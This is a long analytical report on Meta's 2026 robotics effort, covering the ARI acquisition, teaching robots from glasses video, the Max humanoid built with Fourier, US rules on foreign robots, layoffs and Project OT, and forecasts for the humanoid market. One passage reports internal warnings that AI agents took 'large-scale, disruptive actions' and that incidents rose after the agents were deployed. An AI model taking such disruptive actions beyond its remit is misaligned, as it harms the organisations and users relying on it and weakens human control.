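Retargeting loses a lot of information, and the most serious loss is probably touch. A video of someone holding an egg shows where the fingers are but hardly anything about how hard they press. People feel an object slipping and tighten their grip before they could see it move. A robot that copies only finger positions may therefore squeeze too hard or too gently even when its movements look right, which is Bosworth's problem with the glass of water.

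Pinto's laboratory had worked on this too. *eFlesh* (2025), by Pattabiraman, Huang, Panozzo and colleagues, describes a touch sensor that can be made with a hobbyist's 3D printer. Pressure on its soft printed structure moves small magnets inside, and a circuit below measures the change in the magnetic field. The sensor located a contact to within about half a millimeter and detected slipping with 95% accuracy, even with objects that were not used in training. In four tasks that required accuracy of less than a millimeter, robots that combined the sensor with cameras succeeded in 91% of attempts, a 40% improvement over cameras alone.

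This shows that touch matters for delicate work. But even if a robot can sense touch, the recordings from glasses that it is supposed to learn from contain no touch data. A developer could ask people to wear gloves with sensors, but that would make the recording less natural and much harder to collect in large amounts. Meta's wristband, which detects the electrical activity of muscles, might provide a rough measure of grip, though Meta's public statements about ARI don't mention this possibility.

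Other losses come from differences between the robot's body and a person's. Many robot hands have fewer joints than a human hand, so retargeting may have to replace a movement with the nearest one the robot can make, which doesn't always work. If the robot's thumb can't turn far enough to face its index finger, the fingertips may end up a centimeter from where they should be, and the key falls. This is less of a problem for a robot with human proportions, which is one reason to give a robot five fingers and place its cameras where a person's eyes would be.

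### The possible advantage of a company that sells glasses

Meta sells camera glasses to the public, which puts cameras on far more people's faces than a robotics startup of ARI's size could have. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), one of the largest research collections of first-person video, contains 3,670 hours of everyday activity recorded by 931 people. Facebook's researchers organized the project with universities in several countries. If 10,000 owners of Meta's glasses agreed to record an hour of housework a day, they would exceed that total on the first day. Their recordings would also come from thousands of different kitchens, and a robot needs that variety to work in a kitchen it has never seen.

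This advantage is potential and easy to overstate. People mostly use camera glasses to take short clips of things that interest them, which seldom include chores such as unloading a dishwasher. The video may not show their hands at all. Research glasses like Project Aria have extra cameras and motion sensors that make it easier to recover positions in space, and consumer glasses may not record enough to replace them. Neither Wang's post nor Meta's statement to Bloomberg mentions glasses, and coverage of the deal includes no report that Meta trains robots on its customers' recordings. A rival that sells no glasses could also pay people to wear cameras at work.

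The privacy objection is serious even if every wearer agrees to be recorded, because a visiting friend, a child or a home care patient may appear in the recording without having consented. Recordings of housework can also show bedrooms, bathrooms, letters and medicine bottles, and blurring faces would leave most of this visible. Trust in the devices is also a problem. WinFuture's *Meta baut humanoiden Roboter* (2026), a German report on Meta's robots, links to a story on the same site about Meta's smart glasses recording users' conversations unprompted.

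EgoZero suggests a partial answer. If software on the glasses reduced a recording to a few moving points and deleted the video, Meta would learn how a hand opened a drawer without seeing what was inside. But much of the value of human data is in the video. A model meant to recognize thousands of objects and follow spoken instructions needs to see those objects, and models like EgoVLA learn from the images. If Meta wants a more general robot, it will probably want to keep more video of people's homes.

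### Max, the prototype built in Shanghai

On October 31, 2026, six months after the purchase, The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push* reported that Meta had built a complete humanoid robot with the Chinese robotics company Fourier, citing people familiar with the work. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026). But a Meta spokesperson told The Information that the collaboration was purely for internal research and experiments, which amounts to confirming that the two companies work together. The details of the robot still depend on unnamed sources.

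WinFuture gives the fullest account of the prototype, which Meta calls Max. It is about 1.5 meters tall, weighs about 48 kilograms and runs on Jetson Thor, a computer that Nvidia makes for robots. It has a screen for a face, speakers in its chest and five-fingered hands that can hold small objects such as bottles and toys. Li-Chen Miller, Meta's vice president for robotics, spent almost two months at Fourier's factory in Shanghai. The companies finished Max in three months, and Meta showed it at an internal robotics meeting at the end of August, so work must have begun by about the end of May, within weeks of the ARI deal or before it.

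Fourier's experience from three generations of robots explains some of the speed. Meta and Fourier changed the body's proportions, the head and the arrangement of the cameras. EconoTimes, which had only Reuters' short version of the story, without the design details, compares the report with Fourier's GR-3 model and warns that nobody had said Max was based on it. According to the published figures, the GR-3 is 15 centimeters taller and 23 kilograms heavier than Max. A lighter robot does less damage if it falls on someone, which matters more in a living room than in a factory.

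The reported goals for Max concern communication more than housework. Max was meant to recognize spoken commands from about five meters away and gestures such as waving from about three, keep eye contact, and show whether it was listening, thinking, speaking or unsure about a task. These are sensible requirements for a machine that shares a home with people, and they fit Meta's description of ARI's work on understanding human behavior. But WinFuture gives no figures for how often Max completes a household task, or how much of one it can do without a person's help. WinFuture mentions the purchase of ARI as an earlier step in strengthening Meta's robotics team, but doesn't explain what the former ARI staff contributed.

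Meta and Fourier began developing a second version, Max 2, in September. They plan to give it a new torso, better hands, a projector, and extra sensors that should help it climb stairs and navigate. Meta was also looking for engineers in Shanghai and Shenzhen to develop prototypes.

Reports differ on whether Meta intends to sell the robots. Meta's spokesperson said there was no plan to do so. TMTPost's Chinese report *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”* cites people familiar with the project who say its final goal is a finished consumer product, with no date set. It also reports that Bosworth has presented the humanoid within Meta as the physical embodiment of Muse, Meta's consumer AI assistant. TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026) reconciles the two accounts by describing the current machines as research units meant to support a future consumer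 robot, which the spokesperson's denial does not rule out.

Meta would sell or rent a robot body for Muse under its own name, whereas an Android for robots would be technology it supplies to other companies for their machines. Google does both with phones, so Meta need not choose yet. It matters more for the argument about the job cuts that both ideas start in the home. The reports on Max describe a helper that picks up toys, and they contain nothing about offices or the work of the people Meta dismissed in May.

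### The American rule on foreign robots

A Meta robot from Shanghai would face a legal obstacle in the United States. On July 28, 2026, while Max was under development, the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a national security risk. Equipment on the list can't receive the FCC authorization that almost every device with a radio needs. In practice, this shuts new models out of the American market, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The government's reasons include the risk that foreign powers could use the robots for surveillance or take control of them remotely.

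The rule covers humanoids, which Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) names explicitly, along with four-legged robots and mobile warehouse robots. The definition covers machines over 4.4 pounds that move on the ground, can operate at a distance from a person, and have a sensor, a network connection and controlling software. Max weighs more than 20 times the minimum and has cameras, and a robot that serves as the body of an online assistant is unlikely to work without a network connection.

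To count as domestic, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, a share that rises to 75% in 2029. Morrison Foerster adds that the component requirement doesn't apply to commercial off-the-shelf products, an exception that Sidley's analysis doesn't mention. Even with that exception, a robot from a factory in Shanghai fails the manufacturing requirement, whether the company that makes it is Chinese or, like Meta, American.

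Meta could apply for a Conditional Approval, which only the Department of War can grant for robots. According to Sidley, it would have to apply by January 1, 2028 and commit to a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a product that relies heavily on a Chinese supply chain, even with such commitments.

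The FCC has shown some flexibility toward robots it authorized before the rule. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 bulletin from the law firm Wiley, reports the first waiver that lets a company change such a robot's hardware. This is unlikely to help Max. Robots without an authorization on July 28 don't qualify for the exemption, even if their makers had already developed them, and Meta didn't show Max to its own employees until a month later.

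The rule denies the authorization that companies need to import, market or sell a device, but it doesn't forbid an American company to develop and test a robot in Shanghai. It is less clear whether the company could bring a few prototypes to California. The FCC's import rules have long made an exception for limited numbers of devices that a company uses for testing and product development and doesn't sell, but the July notice doesn't address whether the exception applies to robots on the list. Meta and Fourier began work on Max 2 about a month after the rule took effect, so the rule evidently did not end their collaboration.

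The rule could still influence which version of Meta's plan reaches American customers. Sidley points out that it depends on where a robot's hardware comes from, even though it defines a robot to include the AI model that controls the machine. Meta could license its software to a company that builds humanoids in the United States from mostly American parts, and the finished robot would not be on the list. To sell a successor to Max in the United States under its own name, Meta will probably have to find another factory.

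## The critics' account: workers dismissed while the company invests in robots

Critics accuse Meta of dismissing people to pay for AI and robots, of replacing those people with machines, and of valuing machines more than its staff. Coverage of the ARI deal tends to treat these accusations as one, but any of them could be true without the others. For instance, a company can replace people with software that is too cheap to need funding from layoffs.

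### What the layoffs saved

Meta's own executives supplied most of the evidence for the charge that the job cuts were funding its spending elsewhere. Gale's memo had presented the cuts as a way to offset other investments, and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors much the same on April 29. The Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg tells Meta employees AI tools are not driving job cuts* (2026) quotes her as saying that a "leaner operating model" would let Meta move faster and help offset its "substantial investments".

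Zuckerberg spoke more plainly at the April 30 staff meeting, where he named computing and people as Meta's main costs. He said that investing more in one leaves "less capital to allocate to the other", according to Allwork.Space's *CEO Zuckerberg Admits Meta Cut Jobs To Fund AI Push* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026) uses these remarks to make the most forceful version of the charge. It argues that Meta could afford its workforce but chose to spend the money on machines, in this case servers and chips. By Zuckerberg's own logic, the remaining employees compete for capital with every new data center.

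The job cuts save Meta little compared with its capital spending. Median pay at Meta was $388,200 in 2025, according to Wired figures cited in the Miami Herald article. If the 8,000 dismissed employees cost $300,000–400,000 each per year, Meta saves $2.4–3.2 billion a year, about 2% of the $135 billion midpoint of its capital spending forecast at the time. Adding the 6,000 open roles that Meta closed, at the same assumed pay, raises the share to 3–4%.

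Meta gained even less in 2026. Ending the workers' pay on May 20 would have saved the company $1.5–2.0 billion by the end of the year, but it recorded $1.18 billion in severance for the same people in its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

But payroll and capex are not directly comparable. Capex reduces profit more slowly than wages do, so the 2% figure understates how much the layoffs helped Meta. In the second quarter, Meta's capex was $31.1 billion, but depreciation and amortization, the part of earlier purchases charged to that quarter, was only $6.4 billion, up $2.0 billion from a year earlier. An increase of that size in each of four quarters would reduce annual profit by $8 billion, and the savings on pay would offset 30–40% of that. The layoffs therefore do more to protect this year's profit margin than to fund construction. The savings will offset a smaller share of depreciation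 costs as more of the equipment from 2026 starts to depreciate.

The layoffs save Meta less in cash, because part of an employee's pay is stock. Meta got far more cash by borrowing and by stopping share buybacks. It spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, and it raised $24.9 billion in long-term debt in the second quarter. Each amount is at least seven times a year's savings from the layoffs.

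Cash had become tighter by the fall. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Operating profit would have risen without a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, but it fell to $13.0 billion. Meta will pay the states over a decade, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), so the settlement probably explains little of the negative cash flow.

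At the assumed pay, the layoffs save $0.6–0.8 billion a quarter, which is no longer trivial next to a shortfall of $2.1 billion. But Meta held $90 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, and it had chosen the level of capital spending that produced the shortfall. The critics' claim that the layoffs funded AI infrastructure is therefore right in a limited sense, since the cuts covered a small part of the bill and Meta could have paid it without them.

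### How much could have gone to robots

The charge is much weaker for robots. Meta never disclosed the price of ARI, but its accounts show that it spent $101 million in cash on all acquisitions of businesses and intangible assets in the quarter it bought ARI, so it paid at most that much cash for the company at the time. That is about a year's pay for 250–340 of the dismissed employees. Meta may also have paid in stock or promised the founders money later, which the cash figure would not include.

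Meta does not publish a robotics budget. The closest figure is for Reality Labs, the division where the robotics group began, which had costs of about $5.1 billion in the second quarter, or 12% of Meta's total. If robotics made up a tenth of that, which is only a guess, it would be 1.2% of Meta's spending. Reality Labs' operating loss hardly changed from a year earlier, so the division is unlikely to contain a large new robotics program.

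Training robot models also takes computing power, which Meta pays for largely through capex. One percent of $135 billion in capex is $1.35 billion, about half of what the layoffs save in a year. Meta could therefore spend an amount on robots comparable to its savings on pay, even if robots were a tiny part of its capex. No public figure shows that Meta spends this much on robots. Even with such a figure, nobody could trace the money saved on a particular salary to a robot hand rather than a server, since the money for both comes from the same pool.

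Meta would have faced almost the same bill for data centers without a robotics program, and so almost the same pressure to cut costs. The robotics program may even be competing with the data centers for money. Gerut reports that Meta said in October it would move investment from Reality Labs to its AI effort, which could leave less for the robotics work in Reality Labs.

### Project OT

Meta's employees were the first to accuse the company of replacing workers with AI, and many believed they were training the software that would take their jobs. The best evidence for the accusation appeared in August 2026, three months after the layoffs. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), by Katie Paul of Reuters, described an internal plan called Project OT, short for "Organization Transformation". It drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and on interviews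 with more than 20 people.

Zuckerberg and his senior staff devised the plan in January at his compound in Hawaii. AI agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller human teams would supervise them. Executives explored scenarios that would shrink many teams by as much as 60%, by moving some people to new units and dismissing others. One human resources executive expected the layoffs to match or exceed Meta's cuts of about 25% three years earlier. The first wave was planned for May and the second for November.

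An internal post, the AI-Native Playbook, set out what a team would look like afterward. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the Reuters investigation, describes "pods" of three to five people in place of teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Everyone in a pod would have the title "builder", and one unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people. Executives had taken the idea partly from AI startups they visited in Asia, and by June at least 11 units had adopted it.

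On the night of May 19, hours before the first dismissals, Zuckerberg called off the planning for November. Reuters could not determine why, but it describes employees in open revolt, agents that were failing to deliver the expected gains, and investors who doubted the spending. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, attributes the decision to AI that wasn't good enough.

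That is plausible, but the best figures for it come from a post Bosworth wrote in June, after the decision. Zuckerberg may have seen earlier signs. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* mentions reliability warnings from infrastructure teams in March and an April post about agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". There is equally good evidence of staff anger, as the share of favorable answers in Meta's internal survey fell from 74% to 55%.

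Meta confirmed that the plan existed, that it had two waves and that some scenarios reached 60%. It described Project OT as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work such as producing training data. Meta said that the 60% applied only to certain teams, that several major units were excluded, and that the scenarios always included moving people to other jobs as an alternative to layoffs. It added that it "didn't move forward with every scenario" and that nobody had assumed it would.

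These are fair objections to any claim that Meta meant to replace 60% of its staff, but the May layoffs were still the first wave of a plan for AI to take over employees' work. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, suspects that Meta intended to dismiss 30–40% of the whole company, though the published documents don't contain such a figure.

The plan is hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg told staff on April 30, when he said that the cuts were unrelated to the new "AI native" structure and that more efficient work with AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs". This may have been true in a narrow sense, if Meta chose the 10% figure to meet a budget and no agent could yet do an employee's job. But employees had good reason to distrust the denial, because Meta was still planning the November wave when he spoke. The company had also dismissed a Reuters report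 of large layoffs as "speculative" in March, two months after the retreat in Hawaii.

Project OT concerned software agents doing office work, not robots, and Meta wouldn't have needed humanoids even if it had carried out the most drastic scenario in full.

### Recording employees at work

Meta announced on April 21, two days before the layoff memo, that it was installing tracking software on the work computers of its American staff. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots. eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* lists Gmail, Google's chat service, an internal AI tool and the code editor most Meta engineers use among the applications it covered. Bosworth told employees that they could not opt out on a company laptop, according to The Next Web's *Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs to pay for AI* (2026).

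Meta wanted the recordings because finished work is poor training data for an agent that has to operate a computer. A completed spreadsheet shows the result but not which menus the employee opened, where they clicked by mistake or how they corrected the error. The method resembles the one Wang favored for robots, except that the agent controls a cursor instead of a hand.

More Perfect Union, an American labor news organization, published part of the April 30 recording in which Zuckerberg defended training AI on the company's own people. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that models "learn from watching really smart people do things". He argued that Meta's engineers were on average more intelligent than the people it could otherwise hire for such tasks, and that rivals without thousands of strong engineers could not improve their models' coding as fast. Three weeks after the recording, Meta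 began dismissing some of its engineers. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition against the tracking, according to Raw Story's *'Meta said it out loud'*.

The recording shows that Meta wanted its agents to learn the employees' skills, but not that agents replaced the 8,000 dismissed workers. Meta announced the tracking only a month before the dismissals, which almost certainly left too little time to train agents on the data, test them and put them to work. It paused the program in June.

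Twenty-six employees have since sued Meta, alleging that its AI systems targeted workers on medical leave for the layoffs. The accusation is serious, but whether software helped decide who lost a job is a separate question from whether software now does that job.

### Whether agents had taken over the work

Bosworth gave the clearest measure of what the agents had achieved in his June post. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen only 36%.

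Project OT required far more than a 36% increase from a workforce of about the same size, though most companies would welcome that gain if the features were good. A team that loses 60% of its members has to increase its output per person by 150% to keep total output level. The agents also brought problems. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%. In June, hackers used Meta's new AI customer support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House. Meta declined to comment on the internal figures.

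Zuckerberg conceded some of this. *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported on June 12 that he had admitted errors in an overhaul that affected about a fifth of the staff. The Miami Herald quotes him telling employees that the new AI jobs had let Meta shrink teams because it "could transfer some people back" if it had cut too deeply somewhere. Meta did let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

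In July, Mark Zuckerberg told a staff meeting that agents had not advanced as quickly as Meta's leaders expected, according to The News International's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (2026). He still predicted benefits within three to six months, which extends into January 2027. His remarks are therefore evidence against the idea that agents could do the dismissed workers' jobs in May, but much weaker evidence about what agents can do by December.

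Jain's article on the ARI deal goes beyond the evidence when it reports Zuckerberg as saying that a job for 100 people might now need only 10. The remark does not appear in Reuters' report of the April 30 recording or in the passages that Outlook Business relays from The Wall Street Journal. He did tell investors something similar on January 28, that one highly skilled person could now handle projects that once needed large teams, according to Storyboard18's *Zuckerberg says 2026 will redefine how Meta works* (2026). The figures of 100 and 10 may come from another occasion, but they are not an established part of his explanation to staff. The AI-Native Playbook, with its pods of three to five, implied a smaller reduction, of between two and seven to one.

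The jobs Meta cut only partly fit the charge that it is replacing workers with machines. Business Insider examined disclosures that list the positions of 4,665 dismissed employees, mainly in California and around Seattle. *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* (纯钧, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's count, lists more than 1,400 managers, nearly 1,000 software engineers without management duties, 419 data scientists and 301 product managers. Almost none of this work is physical, though AI agents were already writing some of the engineers' code. The managers' dismissals are harder to attribute to replacement, because Meta had been trying to remove layers of middle management since 2023.

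After the May layoffs, Zuckerberg told employees that he did not expect another company-wide round in 2026. This assurance did not cover cuts within single teams, or anything after December. Meta had apparently kept to it by early December, but the workforce still shrank further. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports 66,775 employees on September 30, 15% fewer than a year earlier and about 12,000 fewer than at the end of 2025. The May layoffs and two smaller rounds earlier in the year account for about 9,700 of these. The rest of the decline must come from resignations and other departures that outnumbered new hires.

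### Blaming AI for other decisions

Some skeptics doubt that AI explains such layoffs at all. They suspect that companies that hired too many people blame AI because investors prefer a story about new technology to an admission of poor planning. This practice is called "AI washing".

Meta's hiring gives this view some support. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that the company had ended 2025 with 78,865 employees, 6% more than a year before, after hiring aggressively for two years. That increase is about 4,500 people, so reversing it would account for more than half of the May layoffs. Gergely points out that Meta dismissed a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023 and then grew back to its old size. Zuckerberg took the blame for the 2022 layoffs, saying "I got this wrong" (Fortune, 2026).

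But Meta is an imperfect example of AI washing. A company that wanted to promote its AI would say that the technology had made the employees unnecessary, and Zuckerberg told his staff that it had not. He blamed the cost of AI, and the company's accounts show that this cost is real. Overhiring may explain why Meta believed it could do without 8,000 people, while the spending on AI explains why it cut them in the spring of 2026. Zuckerberg's explanation was misleading mainly because it left out Project OT, and so understated how much Meta's hopes for AI had shaped the cuts.

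Zuckerberg gave investors a more enthusiastic account of those hopes, publicly claiming that AI coding tools had raised output per engineer by 30% since early 2025, and by 80% in a year for the heaviest users. The Next Web contrasts these claims with his denial to employees and suggests two explanations. The gains may have been too small to affect decisions about staff, or Meta may have worded its message more carefully for people about to lose their jobs. Project OT makes the second explanation more likely, though the weak figures for new features partly support the first.

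### Machines and staff

Criticism of Meta's priorities comes mainly from current and former employees. Jeremy Bernier, a software engineer whom Meta laid off, wrote that a team is bound to turn "toxic" if one member loses their job every six months. An Instagram employee told Wired that only the executives were happy. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) attributes the heated atmosphere at Meta to layoffs, surveillance and departures.

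Pay is the critics' most concrete evidence. Median compensation at Meta fell from $417,400 in 2024 to $388,200 in 2025, while offers to AI researchers reportedly reached $100 million. Shortly before a smaller round of layoffs in March, Meta disclosed stock options worth up to $921 million each for Bosworth and two other executives, which pay out in full only if the company's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031. The Next Web points out that lower labor costs would help the executives toward that target.

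Meta also had the money to keep the 8,000 employees. It made an operating profit of $41.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and keeping them would have cost about 3–4% of its profit at that rate. The layoffs were therefore a choice, and employees are entitled to judge the company by it.

Meta can reply that it gave 7,000 people new work and that shareholders also made a sacrifice, since it stopped buying back stock. Its overall spending on people did not fall, either. Stock-based pay rose from $4.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $7.7 billion a year later, and that $2.9 billion increase is about as large as a full year's savings from the layoffs. Meta doesn't say who received the stock, but in January Meta (2026) forecast that pay would be the second-largest cause of rising expenses in 2026, after infrastructure, because of its investment in technical talent. The critics would be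 more accurate to say that Meta values computers and AI specialists above the rest of its staff. The specialists it favors include the former ARI employees, whom it paid to acquire.

Zuckerberg has answered by predicting plenty of jobs overall, though he allowed in a 6,500-word essay that individual companies may employ fewer people. Meta also now runs advertisements about "betting on people". In July Zuckerberg told The Wall Street Journal that work on AI had "net created a lot of jobs" because of the infrastructure it needs, according to Outlook Business (2026). Even if he is right about the total, jobs building data centers are of little use to most of the managers, engineers and data scientists Meta dismissed.

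## The investors' and rivals' account: human labor as the market for robots

ARI's website offered its AI for robots in "high-value labor markets", a phrase the company never defined. It could mean highly paid work, such as surgery or underwater welding, or work for which employers can't find enough people, such as night shifts in nursing homes. It could also mean ordinary, low-paid work done by so many people that their combined wages are huge. The meaning affects what a company would build, because a surgical robot can be expensive and do only one thing, while a robot that stacks boxes has to be cheap and handle boxes of every size.

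### What ARI and AIX seem to have meant

TechCrunch's *Meta buys robotics startup to bolster its humanoid AI ambitions* describes ARI's models as meant for all types of physical labor, with household chores as the example. Chores don't fit easily with the idea of highly paid work. People do most of them without pay, and those who clean for a living earn little. American janitors and building cleaners earned a median of $36,840 in 2025, against $50,980 for all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hand Laborers and Material Movers*.

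Wang's insistence on a general-purpose agent also suggests a focus on ordinary work. A company that wanted only a few well-paid jobs would do better to build a specialized machine for each. A general-purpose machine makes more sense when the money is spread over thousands of different tasks. ARI's phrase is therefore best read as referring to large total wages, though this reading is based on a few sentences of publicity.

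AIX's statements are vaguer. AIX Ventures announced its second fund, of $202 million, under the heading "AI and the Future of Work", which could equally refer to office software. Its 2023 investment in Emancro is more informative. The startup was developing robots that restock medication cabinets and assemble medication trays in hospitals. TeaserClub's *AIX Ventures*, a database entry, describes this work as very labor-intensive and presents the robots as a way to free up medical staff. The robots are valuable mainly because nurses' time is scarce. AIX has evidently backed a robot company on that argument, but this doesn't show that ARI had the same customers in mind.

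A labor shortage is also a poor predictor of robot sales. By 2018 the Japanese government had spent well over $300 million on developing robots to care for elderly people, according to Humanoid.guide's *Roland Berger projects $750 billion humanoid market by 2035*. Yet a survey of more than 9,000 care institutions found that only about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019. Japan had a labor shortage, but that didn't ensure that the robots would work or that nursing homes could afford them.

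Wang used different language about Meta. THE Journal's *Meta Pushes into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup* (2026) quotes Wang's hope of bringing "personal superintelligence into the physical world". That suggests a helper for individuals more than a hired workforce, and it fits the household robot Meta later built with Fourier. ARI used the labor-market phrase to present itself to customers and investors before the sale, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Meta intends to sell.

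### Selling against the wage bill

In *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy*, a Morgan Stanley podcast episode (Jonas and Zhong, 2025), Adam Jonas, who led the bank's research on cars, measured the market for humanoid robots by what employers spend on work the robots might do. Analysts usually add up what customers already spend on a product, but Jonas guessed that the companies involved had revenues only in the single-digit millions of dollars. The world's workers number about 4 billion, and at $10,000 each they earn $40 trillion a year, which Jonas put at 30–40% of the world's economic output. A robot industry that captured 1% of those wages would take in $400 billion a year.

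The attraction for a salesperson is that the customer already has the budget. A warehouse pays for thousands of hours of lifting every week. If a robot company offers the same lifting for less, the warehouse saves money without having to find a new use for the machine. The robot company can charge by the hour, much as a staffing agency does, and its yearly revenue is

*R* = *H* × *p*, with *c* < *p* < *w*.

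Here *H* is the number of hours of human work that the robots take over in a year, and *p* is the price customers pay per hour of that work. The price must be below the wage, *w*, or customers would keep their employees, and above *c*, the cost of providing the robot, or the company would lose money. A robot that works at half a person's speed needs two hours to replace one hour of human work. An employee costs more than the wage because of payroll taxes and insurance, but a robot also has extra costs for the customer, such as supervision and changes to the building, so the wage is a reasonable limit for a rough calculation.

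The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,940,300 American jobs moving freight and stock by hand in 2025. Median pay was $40,240 a year, or $19.35 an hour according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 53-7062.00*. If everyone worked a full-time year of 2,080 hours, they would work 6.1 billion hours, though the true total is somewhat lower because part-time work is common. Suppose a robot company charges $15 an hour.

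| Share of hours taken over (assumed) | Hours per year | Robot revenue at $15 an hour | Customers' savings against the median wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 306 million | $4.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 15% | 917 million | $13.8 billion | $4.0 billion |

The two shares are the lowest and highest rates that Goldman Sachs assumed for some other occupations in 2024, not estimates of what robots can do in a warehouse. The calculation still shows why investors find the argument exciting. Wagedex's *Laborers and Freight, Stock, and Material Movers, Hand Salary*, which reproduces the official figures, gives the occupation's mean pay, the right figure for calculating a total, as $42,260. The combined wages come to about $125 billion a year, more than three times the $38 billion that Goldman once forecast for humanoid robots worldwide in 2035. Pay in this one American occupation is well below the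 national median, so it is a "high-value" labor market only in total wages.

### Where the argument is weak

Jonas's $40 trillion includes the wages of accountants, teachers and programmers, most of whose work a humanoid would not do. Software may compete for some of those wages, as Meta's Project OT was supposed to, but a robot maker's market shouldn't include them. The average wage in his estimate is also only $10,000 a year, or less than $5 an hour for full-time work. A robot that is a bargain in Ohio at $15 an hour would cost more than three times as much as that average worker.

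A more basic objection is that the wage sets only an upper limit on what a robot company can charge. Once several companies sell similar machines, competition pushes the price toward the cost of providing the robot, and most of the saving goes to employers and perhaps to their customers. Washing machines took over an enormous amount of labor, but their manufacturers never earned anything close to the wages that people would have been paid to do the same washing.

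Humanoids could follow the same course because some are already cheap. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree's average selling price had fallen to about $25,000 by the spring of 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). If a $25,000 robot could do a freight mover's job for 4,000 hours a year and lasted five years, the machine would cost $1.25 an hour, about 6% of the median wage. Software, repairs and supervision would add to that. Today's robots can't do the whole job, but even if they could, revenue from them could be far lower than the wages they replaced.

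However, today's wages don't limit the total work robots might do. A cheap household robot could do chores that nobody is currently paid for, and families who would never hire a housekeeper might rent a robot. Investors who expect this market to be larger than the one for replacing paid work have a reasonable argument, but they can't use the wage bill to support it.

### What the bank forecasts count

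Tech Observer's *Meta acquires humanoid robotics startup ARI to advance AI ambitions* cited Goldman's forecast of $38 billion by 2035 and Morgan Stanley's of $5 trillion by 2050 as signs that estimates vary widely. Morgan Stanley's figure is about 130 times Goldman's, but it is for a date 15 years later, and both banks have since changed their figures.

Goldman Sachs counts robot sales in a single year. Its first forecast, which its *Humanoid Robots* summarizes, was a market of at least $6 billion within 10 to 15 years. In January 2024, *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024) raised the forecast to $38 billion, after the two analysts quadrupled the bank's estimate of shipments in 2035 to 1.4 million robots. AI for robots had improved faster than they expected, and the cost of parts for an advanced humanoid had fallen by 40% in a year, to $150,000.

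Du and Isayama checked whether there would be demand for so many robots by supposing that humanoids replaced 5–15% of workers in car factories and in four dangerous kinds of work, which would require 1.1–3.5 million machines. Coal mining alone accounts for about 45% of that total, which makes the estimate fragile, since a mine is among the harder places to operate a walking robot. Their estimate of how soon a robot would pay for itself also assumed that it was twice as productive as a person. They considered it an open question whether a general-purpose robot could handle household work such as elder care.

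Goldman raised its 2035 forecast again in the late summer of 2026, from 1.38 million robots worth $38 billion to 6.48 million worth $138 billion, according to 金融界's *高盛：汽车将成为推动人形机器人扩张的主要行业之一* (2026), a Chinese news item. The new base forecast is almost as high as the $154 billion "blue-sky" scenario published with Goldman's first forecast. That scenario required the industry to completely overcome every hurdle of design, technology, affordability and public acceptance.

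Goldman expects online retailers' warehouses to adopt the robots first and car factories second, according to 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. About 40% of the executives it surveyed thought general-purpose robots would automate at least a tenth of their workflows within three to five years, though survey answers are not commitments to buy. In a later report, Goldman kept the 2035 figure but predicted trials in 2027–2029 and large-scale sales only from 2030, according to 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026).

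Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts about a billion robots in use by 2050, with 90% in industry and commerce and 80 million in homes. It assumes that a humanoid in a rich country will cost $50,000 by then, down from $200,000 in 2024, and as little as $15,000 in poorer countries. The report is inconsistent about whether the $5 trillion includes sales from supply chains, repair and support. Its summary includes them, but the text below adds them on top. On the podcast, Jonas defined the figure as the value of the robots sold each year to maintain a population of a billion. It is therefore not a share of the $40 trillion in wages, which Jonas considered a more accurate way to think about the potential.

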